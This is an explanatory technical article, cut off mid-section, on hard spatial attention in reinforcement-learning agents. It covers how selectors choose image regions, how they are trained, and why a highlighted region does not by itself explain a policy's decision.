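# Hard spatial attention in reinforcement-learning policies: what the chosen regions reveal about decisions

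## What a policy with hard spatial attention is and what it guarantees

A neural network with hard spatial attention picks one or a few regions of an image and works from those regions alone. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers have tried it mostly on agents that play video games from the picture on the screen. A large part of its appeal is that an observer can mark the chosen regions at every step. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* that displaying the regions gives some insight into the logic of the agent's behaviour, and other researchers have since made similar statements.

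At each step, an agent receives an observation (here a frame, one still image of the game), takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for every available action, and an action it is certain to take has probability 1. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one full game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the agent's goal as learning a policy that maximises the expected return.

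A single frame often does not contain enough information to choose an action. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. Many policies therefore have a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the newest input and the list's previous values. Training determines what these numbers represent, but they are not labeled.

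In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) combined these pieces in a network that chose both where to look and how to act. In one test, a game called Catch, the agent slid a two-pixel paddle to meet a one-pixel ball falling down a 24-by-24-pixel screen. The network received fine detail only from a 6-by-6-pixel window that it could move. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time, and its window tracked the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it was trained only with a reward for catching the ball.

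### Hard attention, soft attention and saliency maps

A policy with hard attention chooses a few regions of the image and passes only those to the part of the network that picks the action. In the strict version that Querido, Sardinha and Melo built for Atari games and a racing game (*Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), the network chooses a location before it receives any pixels from the new frame.

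Soft attention gives every location a weight and passes on the weighted average. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) used positive weights that add up to 1. They found that the weights outside the attended areas were very close to zero, but because every weight is positive, the design doesn't fully exclude any location.

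A saliency map is a heat map of how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output. Researchers usually compute it after training, for instance by blurring one patch at a time and recording how much the output changes. Saulières classes attention maps as saliency maps, but this section separates them because an attention weight is used to compute the action, whereas blurring a patch afterwards only measures a computation that would have run the same way without it.

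### The two-step form

A policy with hard spatial attention makes two choices per frame, and its probability of taking an action combines them:

$$\pi(a \mid x, m) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} S(l \mid x, m)\; A(a \mid c_l(x),\, l,\, m)$$

- $x$ is the current frame, and $m$ is the memory as it stands when the frame arrives.
- $a$ is an action, and $\pi(a \mid x, m)$ is the probability that the policy takes it.
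- $l$ is a region, one of $L$.
- $S$ is the selector. $S(l \mid x, m)$ is the probability that it picks region $l$ given the frame and the memory.
- $c_l(x)$ is the crop, the image content of frame $x$ inside region $l$.
- $A$ is the action module. It receives the crop, the identity of the region and the memory, and gives a probability to each action.

The formula above sums over regions because the selector may draw any of them. On a given step it draws one, and the action module receives only that region's crop. (A policy that picks several regions at once fits the same form if $l$ stands for the whole set.) The sum averages over what the action module would do with each possible crop. Under soft attention, the averaging happens before the action module runs, so the module receives a single blend of all locations.

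Among published game-playing agents, the hard-attention version of the agent by Sorokin and colleagues comes close to this form. Its selector draws one of 49 locations based on the frame's features and the memory, but its action part outputs a score for each action instead of a probability. In the designs of Mnih and colleagues and of Querido and colleagues, the network chooses the location at the end of the previous step, so the selector does not depend on $x$ and becomes $S(l \mid m)$. How to train a selector when drawing a region is not differentiable is a separate question.

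### One decision, step by step

In an invented shooting game, a four-by-four grid divides the 84-by-84-pixel screen into 16 regions of 21 by 21 pixels, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. The player's ship sits in region 14, in the bottom row. A bomb is falling through region 10, directly above the ship, and an enemy hovers in region 3, in the top row. The agent has four actions: left, right, fire and wait.

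The selector takes the whole frame and the memory as input and divides its probability among three of the 16 regions. The table gives the probability of each of these regions and what the action module would do with its crop.

| Region | Selector's probability | Left | Right | Fire | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (bomb) | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 (enemy) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
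| 14 (own ship) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Whole policy | | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.195 | 0.085 |

The bottom row comes from the formula, which for "right" gives 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.61. If the selector draws region 10, the network crops that region's 441 pixels and passes them to the action module, along with the number 10 and the memory. The action module gives "right" a probability of 0.80. If the policy then samples "right", an observer sees a box around the bomb and then sees the ship move out from under it.

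### The guarantee

Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two frames that are identical inside region $l$, however much they differ elsewhere. Then for every action $a$ and every memory $m$,

$$A(a \mid c_l(x),\, l,\, m) = A(a \mid c_l(x'),\, l,\, m).$$

Once the region and the memory are fixed, pixels outside the region cannot change the action or, if the policy chooses its action at random, the probabilities of each action. This is because the frame enters the action module only through the crop, and two frames that differ only outside the region produce the same crop.

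The guarantee comes from the network's architecture, so it holds for an untrained network with random weights as well as for an expert player. This makes it very reliable but not very informative, because a property that holds for random weights can't be evidence of a strategy.

The guarantee holds only when the chosen region and the memory are both fixed. If the enemy is erased from region 3 while region 10 and the memory are held fixed, the probability of "right" stays at 0.80. But if the selector runs again on the altered frame, its region probabilities may change. If it now assigns 0.9 to region 10 and 0.1 to region 14, the policy's overall probability of "right" rises from 0.61 to 0.75. The action module still responds to those two crops as before, so the change comes from the selector's response to pixels outside the chosen region. Those pixels can also enter the memory through an earlier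 or later choice of region, so the guarantee covers a single decision, not an episode.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as the region. In Catch, the network of Mnih and colleagues received three square patches around its chosen point, 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, with the larger two shrunk to 6 by 6. The widest patch was as wide as the screen. When the patches were centred on the screen, they covered every pixel, but the network lacked fine detail away from the centre. A box drawn around only the sharp 6-by-6 patch would overstate how much of the screen was hidden from the network.

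Seeker, a robot-arm system described in *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a current example of partial coverage. It was trained on human-style demonstrations instead of reward. Its selector takes in the full image from a fixed camera, and the controller receives the crop along with its location and scale. The controller also receives the uncropped view from a second camera near the gripper, so something outside the crop can still reach the controller if the second camera shows it.

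The guarantee does not hold at all for vision-language models that answer questions about an image in text. Many can now crop and enlarge parts of the image as they work, which resembles hard attention, but they keep the full image as input throughout. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models use the crop by replacing a model's first crop with a random one that did not contain the object in question, then checking the text that followed. One model, DeepEyes, reported the object as visible in 98.8% of these cases. Another, CodeV, made the opposite error and denied the object's presence in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it. These two models and a third requested crops on more than 94% of questions, but cropping raised their accuracy by at most three percentage points.

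Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a compatible result in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*. They tested two models on six benchmarks at many points during training, each time with and without the cropping tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Unlike these models, a policy in the two-step form has no full image to use instead of the crop. Its action module may still ignore the crop, but then it can use only the region's identity and the memory.

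### What the guarantee leaves open

Three things remain unknown even when every condition holds.

The chosen region does not show why the selector chose it. In the two-step form, the selector reads the whole frame, so anything on the screen could have led it to choose region 10, including the bomb, the enemy that dropped it, or a score counter that happens to correlate with bombs. The choice of region can even determine the action by itself, if the action module has learned to move right whenever region 10 is chosen, whatever the crop contains.

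The action can also depend on what the memory holds. In Catch, the ball is a single pixel, so a single glimpse can't show its direction, and an agent that anticipates where the ball will land has to use stored positions. In the shooting game, the ship may move right because of something that was on screen five frames ago, which the box on the current frame doesn't show.

Finally, the box limits what the action module could have taken from this frame, but it doesn't show which pixels inside it affected the action, or whether any did. Region 10 contains 441 pixels, including a bomb, some background and perhaps the edge of an explosion.

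### "Interpretable by design"

The best-known claim for hard attention comes from image classification. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le wrote in *Saccader* (2019) that a model in which a controller selects the relevant parts of the input "provides interpretability by design". Their network, also called Saccader, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It computes features for 361 overlapping 77×77-pixel patches of a 224×224-pixel photograph. It then selects a short sequence of patches and averages the category scores from those patches alone. The best version reached 75% accuracy while attending to less than a third of the image.

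Reinforcement-learning researchers have made the same claim about policies. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built agents that act on only the few image patches with the highest importance scores, and called their policies "directly interpretable in pixel space". *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists more interpretable decisions as a benefit of attention in general.

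The phrase can mean "this is what the policy could see" or "this is why it acted". The guarantee establishes only the first, and strictly only for the action module, since the selector may have processed the whole input. The second is a claim about how the trained network uses its inputs, and it needs separate evidence. The two readings are easy to confuse in ordinary wording. For example, Saulières writes of the agents by Tang and colleagues that the technique makes it possible to understand on which patches the agent bases its decision, where "bases" could have either meaning.

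In their conclusion, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that the classifying part of Saccader is interpretable because they limited its input. They conceded that the choices of the part that picks the patches remain "difficult to interpret", because that part works from the whole photograph. When they blacked out the chosen patches, a standard classifier lost more accuracy than when they blacked out patches chosen by other methods. This indicates that the patches contain information about the category, but because the standard classifier was a separate network, the result doesn't show what information Saccader itself used.

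The terms for distinguishing these readings come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. For a policy, a faithful explanation matches what determined the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider one that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, because people will act on it. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

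Researchers disagree to some extent about whether a model's design can guarantee a faithful explanation. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a text classifier in which one network extracts a snippet and another makes its prediction from the snippet alone. The paper calls the result faithful by construction because the predictor had no other text available. This is the same guarantee that hard spatial attention gives for pixels, and it supports claims about what the predictor could use. The paper allows the scores that pick the snippet to be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim researchers should check with the same tests they apply to explanations computed afterwards. Their stricter view seems right for the question of why a policy acted, given how much the guarantee leaves open.

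In the shooting game, "the ship moved right because the policy saw the bomb" is a very plausible explanation. It is faithful if the bomb's pixels in region 10 raised the probability of "right". But suppose a second policy's action module moves right whenever the selector picks region 10, whether or not there is a bomb in it. On this frame, the second policy would draw the same box and make the same move, but the explanation would be wrong about what its action module did.

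## How the region is chosen and how the selector is trained

A selector can't be trained by the usual method for neural networks, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would improve the result (the gradient) and adjusts the weight accordingly. Every step between the weight and the result has to change smoothly, and the choice of a region doesn't. A small change to the selector's weights might raise the probability of region 10 from 0.70 to 0.71, but the network still crops either region 10 or some other region, so no gradient passes from the action back through the crop to the selector.

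With only 16 regions, a designer could run the action module on all 16 crops and differentiate the sum in the two-step formula directly. This multiplies the computation, which hard attention is meant to reduce. It also doesn't extend past one step, because each region leaves the policy with a different memory and may change how the rest of the game unfolds. Published designs instead estimate the gradient from sampled regions, learn a value for each region, or train a soft selector and make it hard afterwards.

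### REINFORCE

Mnih and colleagues trained their selector with REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Take a single decision, and let $Q(l)$ be the average return that follows if the selector draws region $l$. With $\theta$ for the selector's weights, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{l} S_\theta(l \mid x, m)\, Q(l).$$

The probabilities $S_\theta$ change smoothly with the weights even though the drawn region does not. The derivative of $\log S$ equals the derivative of $S$ divided by $S$, so

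$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{l} \nabla_\theta S_\theta(l \mid x, m)\, Q(l) = \sum_{l} S_\theta(l \mid x, m)\, \nabla_\theta \log S_\theta(l \mid x, m)\, Q(l).$$

The last expression is an average over regions that the selector draws, so the agent can estimate it by playing. The agent draws a region, collects a return $R$, and uses $\nabla_\theta \log S_\theta(l \mid x, m)\, R$ as its estimate. The algorithm does not need to differentiate the crop, the action module or the game.

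On average this estimate is correct, but a single sample can be far off. In a game of 1,000 frames, the same few rewards have to judge 1,000 choices of region and 1,000 actions, and a good return may have little to do with the region on any particular frame. Mnih and colleagues reduced this variance by subtracting a baseline $b$, the return that the network expected anyway. For one episode, the estimate becomes

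$$g = \sum_{t} (R_t - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log S_\theta(l_t \mid x_t, m_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that the agent collects after the choice at step $t$. The algorithm averages $g$ over many episodes. The baseline may depend on the frame and the memory but not on the region drawn. Under that condition it leaves the average unchanged, because it contributes $b \sum_l \nabla_\theta S_\theta(l \mid x, m)$, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

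### One update in the shooting game

In the shooting game, the selector gives region 10 (the bomb) a probability of 0.7, region 3 (the enemy) 0.2 and region 14 (the ship) 0.1. Suppose that if the selector draws region 10, the ship usually dodges and the agent collects a return of 10. If it draws either of the other regions, the bomb usually hits and the return is 5. The expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, which is a natural baseline.

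The selector computes a score for each region and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax function. If $S(l)$ is the probability of the drawn region $l$, the derivative of $\log S(l)$ is $1 - S(l)$ with respect to that region's score and $-S(k)$ with respect to the score of any other region $k$. The table shows how much each draw changes the score of region 10.

| Region drawn | Probability | Return | Push on region 10, no baseline | Push on region 10, baseline 8.5 |
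|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (bomb) | 0.7 | 10 | +3.00 | +0.45 |
| 3 (enemy) | 0.2 | 5 | −3.50 | +2.45 |
| 14 (own ship) | 0.1 | 5 | −3.50 | +2.45 |
| Average | | 8.5 | +1.05 | +1.05 |

Both versions push region 10 up by 1.05 on average, but the variance is about 8.9 without the baseline and 0.84 with it. Without the baseline, 30% of the draws push in the wrong direction.

Suppose the selector draws region 3, the bomb hits, and the algorithm makes one update with a step size of 0.1. With the baseline, the probability of region 3 falls from 0.20 to 0.13 and that of region 10 rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Without the baseline, the probability of region 3 rises to 0.34, even though choosing it halved the agent's return. This happens because any positive return then raises the probability of the region that was drawn, and only many more samples would correct the error.

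The update depends on which region the selector drew and what return followed, not on why the return was good. If the selector draws region 10 and the ship dodges the bomb, the update makes region 10 more likely by the same amount whether the action module recognised the bomb or the ship dodged by luck.

### Choosing before the frame arrives

At each step, the recurrent attention model of Mnih and colleagues takes a glimpse of the new frame at the location chosen in the previous step and updates its memory. From the memory it computes an action and a new pair of coordinates, then draws the next location from a bell curve of fixed width centered on those coordinates. Another output learns to predict the return from the memory, and this prediction is the baseline.

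The researchers used coordinates rather than a list of separate regions because they found it difficult to train a selector over more than 25 discrete locations. In Catch, the reward for catching the ball trained both the selector and the action module, and each agent needed 20 million frames. When the same network classified handwritten digits, the correct labels trained the classifier directly, and only the selector depended on REINFORCE.

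Querido and colleagues kept the glimpses and replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. For the selector, PPO compares the new and old probabilities of the region drawn, $r = S_{\text{new}}(l) / S_{\text{old}}(l)$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right).$$

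The advantage $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected, and the clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a bad outcome follows the choice of region 3, lowering that region's probability from 0.20 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.16 on the same data. The action module's objective has the same form and uses the same advantage, so the selector and the action module still share credit or blame for each outcome.

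The selector and the action module have separate memories. The action module's memory receives only the content of the glimpse, while the selector's memory also receives the glimpse's location. In the two Atari games, a glimpse consists of three square patches around one point, 40, 80 and 160 pixels wide, with the two larger ones shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so the widest patch covers about three quarters of the screen in low detail.

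The table gives average test scores over three training runs. The agents trained for 15 million steps in Pong, 20 million in Space Invaders and 5 million in CarRacing. For CarRacing, where the frame is 96 by 96 pixels, the best glimpse had two patches, 40 and 80 pixels wide.

| Agent | Pong | Space Invaders | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, last four full frames | 20.8 | 2,222 | 824 |
| PPO with memory, one full frame at a time | 19.9 | 813 | 660 |
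| Learned glimpses | 19.8 | 544 | 641 |
| Random glimpses | −20.2 | 467 | 590 |

The random agent, which receives glimpses of the same size at random places, is the most useful comparison for interpreting the regions. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it loses almost every point, so the learned locations clearly matter. In Space Invaders the learned selector scores 77 points more than the random agent, but its scores have a standard deviation of 167 across runs. In CarRacing it scores 51 more, with a standard deviation of 57. If random regions earn nearly as much reward as learned ones, the reward depends little on which region is chosen, and training leaves the choice largely undetermined. The CarRacing selector did settle into an odd pattern, confined by borders that don't match the edges of the image, and Querido and colleagues could not explain it.

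Even in Pong, where the researchers expected a human player to watch the ball and their own paddle, the agent mostly kept the sharp patch near the centre of the screen, slightly above the middle. The researchers concluded that it located the paddles in the blurred outer patches. The amount of detail also affected the score, which fell to −15.8 with four patches, the smallest only 20 pixels wide.

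In a longer account of the same agent, Querido and colleagues also trained Tang and colleagues' evolved patch-selecting agent for the same number of hours. It averaged 519 in CarRacing, compared with its published score of 914 after full training.

### What the selector's input implies

Neither of these selectors has access to the current frame when it chooses a region. If a bomb first appears in region 10 on the current frame and the box is already there, the bomb can't have caused that choice. The selector may have predicted the bomb from earlier glimpses, or it may have drawn the region by chance. It can respond to the bomb one frame later at the earliest, and only if the bomb was inside the glimpse. Erasing the bomb from the current frame therefore doesn't change the region chosen for that frame, even if the policy tracks bombs well.

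Because this restricted selector remembers only what earlier glimpses supplied, the boxes over a whole episode mark every pixel the network received, provided that they include the blurred patches. If two episodes have frames that match inside every box, and the random draws are the same, the network will choose the same regions and actions throughout. With a selector that reads the whole frame, this guarantee covers only a single decision.

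A selector that sees the full frame, such as the one in Sorokin and colleagues' hard-attention agent, can respond to a bomb as soon as it appears. A box that lands on the bomb may therefore be a reaction to it, but it could equally be a reaction to anything else on the screen. Giving the selector a blurred view of the surroundings is a compromise. The selector can then respond to large shapes outside the sharp region, but shrinking the image may erase a thin missile.

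### Regions that inform instead of score

The selectors so far learned from the game's reward. Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, trained one without any reward from the task. Their system consists of two agents that share a memory. A glimpse agent chooses where to place a window, and a second agent moves through the environment. The memory is a map of the whole scene, and each step proceeds as follows:

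1. The glimpse agent receives the map, with no access to the current frame, and picks a location.
2. The system writes the content of the window into the map at that location.
3. The acting agent chooses an action from the updated map.
4. A learned model moves the map forward one step, predicting where objects will go, including those outside the window.

The glimpse agent should choose the location $l_t$ that says the most about the next state of the environment, $s_{t+1}$. In information theory this is the mutual information between the two, the amount by which knowing the location reduces uncertainty about the state:

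$$I(s_{t+1}; l_t) = H(s_{t+1}) - H(s_{t+1} \mid l_t).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term requires averaging over all locations that the agent could have chosen, which is impossible when it gets one glimpse per frame, so Sahni and Isbell worked with the second. They assumed that the true state follows a bell curve around $\tau$, the picture of the scene that the system reconstructs from its map. Uncertainty is then low when the squared error of the reconstruction is low. The best way to reduce that error on the next frame is to look where it is currently largest, which gives the glimpse agent its reward:

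$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{window}} \left(s_t^i - \tau_t^i\right)^2.$$

The sum runs over the pixels in the window. The glimpse agent gets more reward the more the scene differs from what the map predicted. Sahni and Isbell acknowledge that this reward is no longer the mutual information, though it worked better than a closer approximation they tried. The derivation also assumes that looking at an error helps correct it. This assumption fails for pure noise, which stays unpredictable however often the agent looks. They describe this as a known weakness of curiosity-based methods.

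They tested the system in PhysEnv, a simulated environment where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. The window covered 6.25% of the image. The reconstruction error per pixel was 0.052 when the selector was trained with their reward, 0.061 with random windows, 0.083 when the selector was trained with the task's reward, and 0.119 when the window followed the acting agent. Training on the task's reward therefore gave a worse reconstruction than choosing windows at random. Among the agents with a limited view, the one using their selector performed the task best, although an agent with the full view did better. In a simpler grid world, all the agents performed about equally well despite large differences in reconstruction error, which suggests that acting well does not always require an accurate reconstruction of the scene.

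In the grid world, the area the window covered changed during training. The window settled first on walls, the largest source of error. After about 10,000 training iterations it moved to the agent, which at the peak was inside more than 70% of the glimpses. By about 20,000 it had shifted to the enemies. By then the map could track the agent's position from its known actions. In one recorded episode, the window almost never returned to the agent after first covering it, yet the reconstruction placed the agent correctly throughout. With a reward like this, an object outside the window may be one that the memory already predicts well, and the action may still depend heavily on it.

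A third kind of reward comes from Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*. They gave their agent, SUGARL, separate outputs for looking and for acting. In Atari games the looking output chooses one of 16 positions for a square window, and a separate network then tries to infer the agent's action $a_t$ from two successive views, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. The agent pays a penalty when the views make this difficult:

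$$r_t = r_t^{\text{game}} - \beta\left(1 - p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ balances the penalty against the game's reward, and the sum of the two trains both outputs. The penalty favours views that show the effects of the agent's actions. SUGARL scored 0.805 with a 50-by-50-pixel window and no view of the surroundings, on a scale where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees the full screen, also after one million steps. It scored 0.421 without the penalty and 0.367 with random windows.

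In the shooting game, each of these rewards could place the box on a different region of the same frame. The game's score favours region 10, because the bomb there decides the return. A reward for surprise favours region 3 if the enemy moves erratically. The penalty in SUGARL favours region 14, because a view of the ship shows which way it moved. Interpreting the box as "the most important thing on the screen" would be roughly right only when the game's score determines its position.

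### Robots that crop before they act

Robotics researchers have mostly avoided REINFORCE. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (Gualtieri and Platt, 2019) uses Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the return that would follow each available choice. The robot makes the choice with the highest prediction, and the algorithm adjusts that prediction towards the reward that follows. Q-learning needs no gradient through the choice.

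The robot first receives a coarse view of the whole workspace and selects a position in it. It then receives a closer view of that position and selects again, repeating this for a fixed number of gazes. The last selections set the position and angle of the gripper. If each gaze divides the remaining volume into eight parts, the network can distinguish $8^L$ positions in $L$ gazes by evaluating $8L$ options. In a task where the robot stands bottles on coasters, the system evaluates 404 options to reach a precision that would require a single-step method to evaluate more than 53 million.

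Although narrowing the view hides information, Gualtieri and Platt proved that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy in a simplified version of their task, where a robot puts pegs on disks in a grid. This is because the closer views retain everything that affects the best choice. The proof depends on details of that task, such as the robot having exactly enough time to place every peg. In their simulations with continuous positions, the robot performed similarly with one, two or three gazes once exploration was switched off, but training with three gazes took about half as long as with one.

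In this design, choosing a region determines most of the action. An observer can be confident that the final box shows where the gripper is about to go, but can infer much less from it about what in the scene led to that choice.

James and Davison (2021), in *Q-attention*, also trained the selector with Q-learning, but added demonstrations. Their selector receives the full 128-by-128-pixel image and a matching map of 3D positions, and predicts a value for every pixel. The system crops 16 by 16 pixels around the pixel with the highest value, and the action module chooses the gripper's next pose from the crop and the robot's own state. Before training, an algorithm searches 100 demonstrations for keyframes, which are moments when the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops. It projects the gripper's position at the next keyframe into the current image, and the selector learns from that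 pixel as an example of a good choice. REINFORCE would not have worked here because it learns only from regions that the current selector drew, and the selector did not draw the regions in the demonstrations.

The demonstrations made it possible to choose among 16,384 pixels, whereas Mnih and colleagues ran into difficulty with 25 locations. The demonstrations also define the chosen region as one close to where the gripper should be at the next keyframe. In a task that involves putting a wine bottle on a rack, the highest values lie on the bottle until the robot grasps it, then move to the rack. The training data marked those places, so this pattern is not evidence that the robot found the relevant object by itself. A later version of the system zooms repeatedly into a 3D grid of the scene until it has located the next position of the gripper, as *Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention with Learned Path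 Ranking* (2022) summarises it. *Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention* (2021) describes the keyframes as "explicit supervision" for where that version should zoom.

Zhuang and colleagues describe several newer systems, from 2025 and 2026, that use other signals. PALM centres its crop on the gripper. *Look, Focus, Act* uses recorded human gaze to decide which parts of the image to process in detail. EyeRobot trains a moving camera with a reward for predicting actions. Regions learned from human gaze will tend to look right to people, so their plausibility isn't evidence that they are faithful.

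Zhuang and colleagues' own system, Seeker, learns its regions from the demonstrated actions, without keyframes or gaze. It avoids the gradient problem by training with soft attention, whose weights change smoothly and can therefore be learned with ordinary gradients. A network assigns weights to 196 patches of the full image, and a temporary module predicts the demonstrated action from the weighted features. The researchers then freeze the network, keep the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the weight, and crop the image to the box around them. A separate policy learns to act from these crops.

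With 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, this policy succeeded in 62.6% of attempts on average, compared with 42.6% for a system that cropped around predicted keyframe positions. On three tasks with a real robot arm, success rose from 48.3% to 76.7%, and from 20% to 60% when the lighting or background changed. The keyframe method failed most visibly when the robot carried coffee beans on a spoon. The gripper never opens or closes during that movement, so the method often missed the place where the spoon and cup meet.

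Learning from actions does little to teach the selector which part of the image is relevant when the robot's position is enough to predict the next action. When the researchers trained Seeker with a wrist camera as well as the fixed one, the region it chose in the fixed camera's image sometimes moved to the next target while the robot was still handling the current one. They attribute this to the wrist camera already supplying the information needed for the current movement. In those cases, an observer who saw only the region from the fixed camera would misidentify the object the robot was handling.

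### What hard attention costs in return

The table compares each policy with the closest version that had the full view. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Policy | What the selector receives | What trains it | With regions | With full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querido and colleagues, Space Invaders | Previous glimpse, partly blurred, and memory | Game reward | 544 | 813 |
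| Sahni and Isbell, PhysEnv | Memory map | Prediction error | Lower | Higher |
| Shang and Ryoo, 26 Atari games | Recent windows | Game reward and own-action penalty | 0.805 | 1 |
| Gualtieri and Platt, pegs on disks | Current scene, coarse to fine | Task reward | Similar | Similar |
| James and Davison, eight robot tasks | Full current image | Task reward and keyframes | Learned the tasks | Learned none |
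| Zhuang and colleagues, six robot tasks | Full current image and robot state | Demonstrated actions | 62.6% | 37.1% |

Hard attention usually lowers the game-playing agents' return. In their published summary, Querido and colleagues report a 33% loss in Space Invaders with 86% fewer pixels. This loss is relative to a full-view agent that also relies on memory. Compared with ordinary PPO, which receives the last four frames at once, the loss is about 75%, and much of it comes from replacing the stacked frames with a memory that didn't store enough. In CarRacing, the loss is 3% compared with the full-view agent with memory and 22% compared with ordinary PPO.

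A blurred view of the surroundings can make up for the agent's restricted view, at least early in training. When Shang and Ryoo added a 20-by-20-pixel version of the area outside the window, SUGARL scored slightly higher overall than the full-view agent after a million steps. They did not find that longer training removes the advantage of a full view. Without the blurred view, the full-view agent reached 4.106 after five million steps and was still learning faster than SUGARL.

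The robot results show the opposite, probably for two reasons. Robot policies often learn from only a hundred demonstrations, so removing irrelevant pixels helps them more than it helps policies trained on millions of game frames. Their selectors also receive the whole current image, so the system can find the right region before discarding the rest.

Seeker provides the clearest evidence of how much the crop itself helps. The policy's success rate was 39.4% when Zhuang and colleagues gave it the full image with the location and size of the box, and 61.2% when they cropped a low-resolution version of the image, so nearly all of the benefit came from removing the surroundings rather than from extra detail. The evidence for Q-attention is less clear. Replacing it with soft attention worked about as badly as using no attention, but James and Davison point out that the soft version wasn't trained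 directly on the keyframes. Their comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a hard crop from that of direct training on where to look.

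## What passes from the chosen region to the action

Information can reach the action through four channels: the picture inside the chosen region, the region's identity, the memory, and the area around the region, which the network may also use to compute the crop's features. A box drawn around the region shows only the first, but viewers will naturally assume that the picture inside it determined the action. The table gives an example of each channel from the shooting game, where the selector picks region 10 and the ship moves right.

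| Channel | What could make the ship move right | What a viewer of the box would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the crop | The bomb's pixels | Which of the 441 pixels mattered, if any |
| Coordinates of the region | The number 10, whatever the region contains | The ship would have moved right even if the region had been empty |
| Features from a wider area | The top of the ship, just below the box | Pixels outside the box affected the action |
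| Memory | A bomb that an earlier box covered five frames ago | The current frame may have had no effect |

Most agents use several of these channels at once, so it is hard to tell which one influenced the action. The clearest evidence comes from agents that lack one of the channels.

### Location without content

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents on several versions of the same Atari games. One version blacked out the background and kept the objects as they were. Another also replaced each object with a plain white rectangle, so the agent received the objects' positions and sizes but not their appearance. An existing object extractor supplied the regions, so these agents did not learn to select them, but comparing the two versions isolates the value of the objects' appearance.

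| Game | Full frame | Objects only | White rectangles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| Skiing | −3,204 | −3,235 | −3,264 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 |

Removing the objects' appearance had almost no effect on the score in three of these games, but lowered it by about 18% in Ms. Pac-Man. There, the rectangles omit details such as the ghosts' colour, which shows whether the ghosts are dangerous. Besides position, the rectangles convey size, which helps to distinguish one kind of object from another. The agents also received the last four frames together, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that this let them infer which way the skier was facing from how the rectangle moved.

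In Riverraid, the player flies along a river and has to avoid the banks, but both masked versions removed the river from the image. The agents scored well anyway, apparently because they had learned the river's course during training. When the researchers straightened the river, the score of the agent with white rectangles fell from 8,077 to 2,705, while that of the agent with the full frame fell only to 6,689. The highlighted objects would not have shown a viewer that the steering depended on the river. The network's weights already held the river's course, so this information did not need to pass through any of the four channels during the game.

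### How AttentionAgent works

AttentionAgent, the evolved agent that Tang and colleagues built, also discards the content of its regions, but it learns which regions to choose. It processes each frame as follows:

1. It shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7-pixel window across it, 4 pixels at a time. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches.
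2. Two small learned layers convert each patch's 147 colour values into two lists of four numbers, a key and a query.
3. Every patch distributes one vote among all 529 patches, including itself, according to how well the keys and queries match.
4. The selector adds up the votes and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.
5. It passes on the horizontal and vertical position of each patch's centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and discards the pixels.
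6. A recurrent controller with 16 units combines these 20 numbers with its memory and outputs the action.

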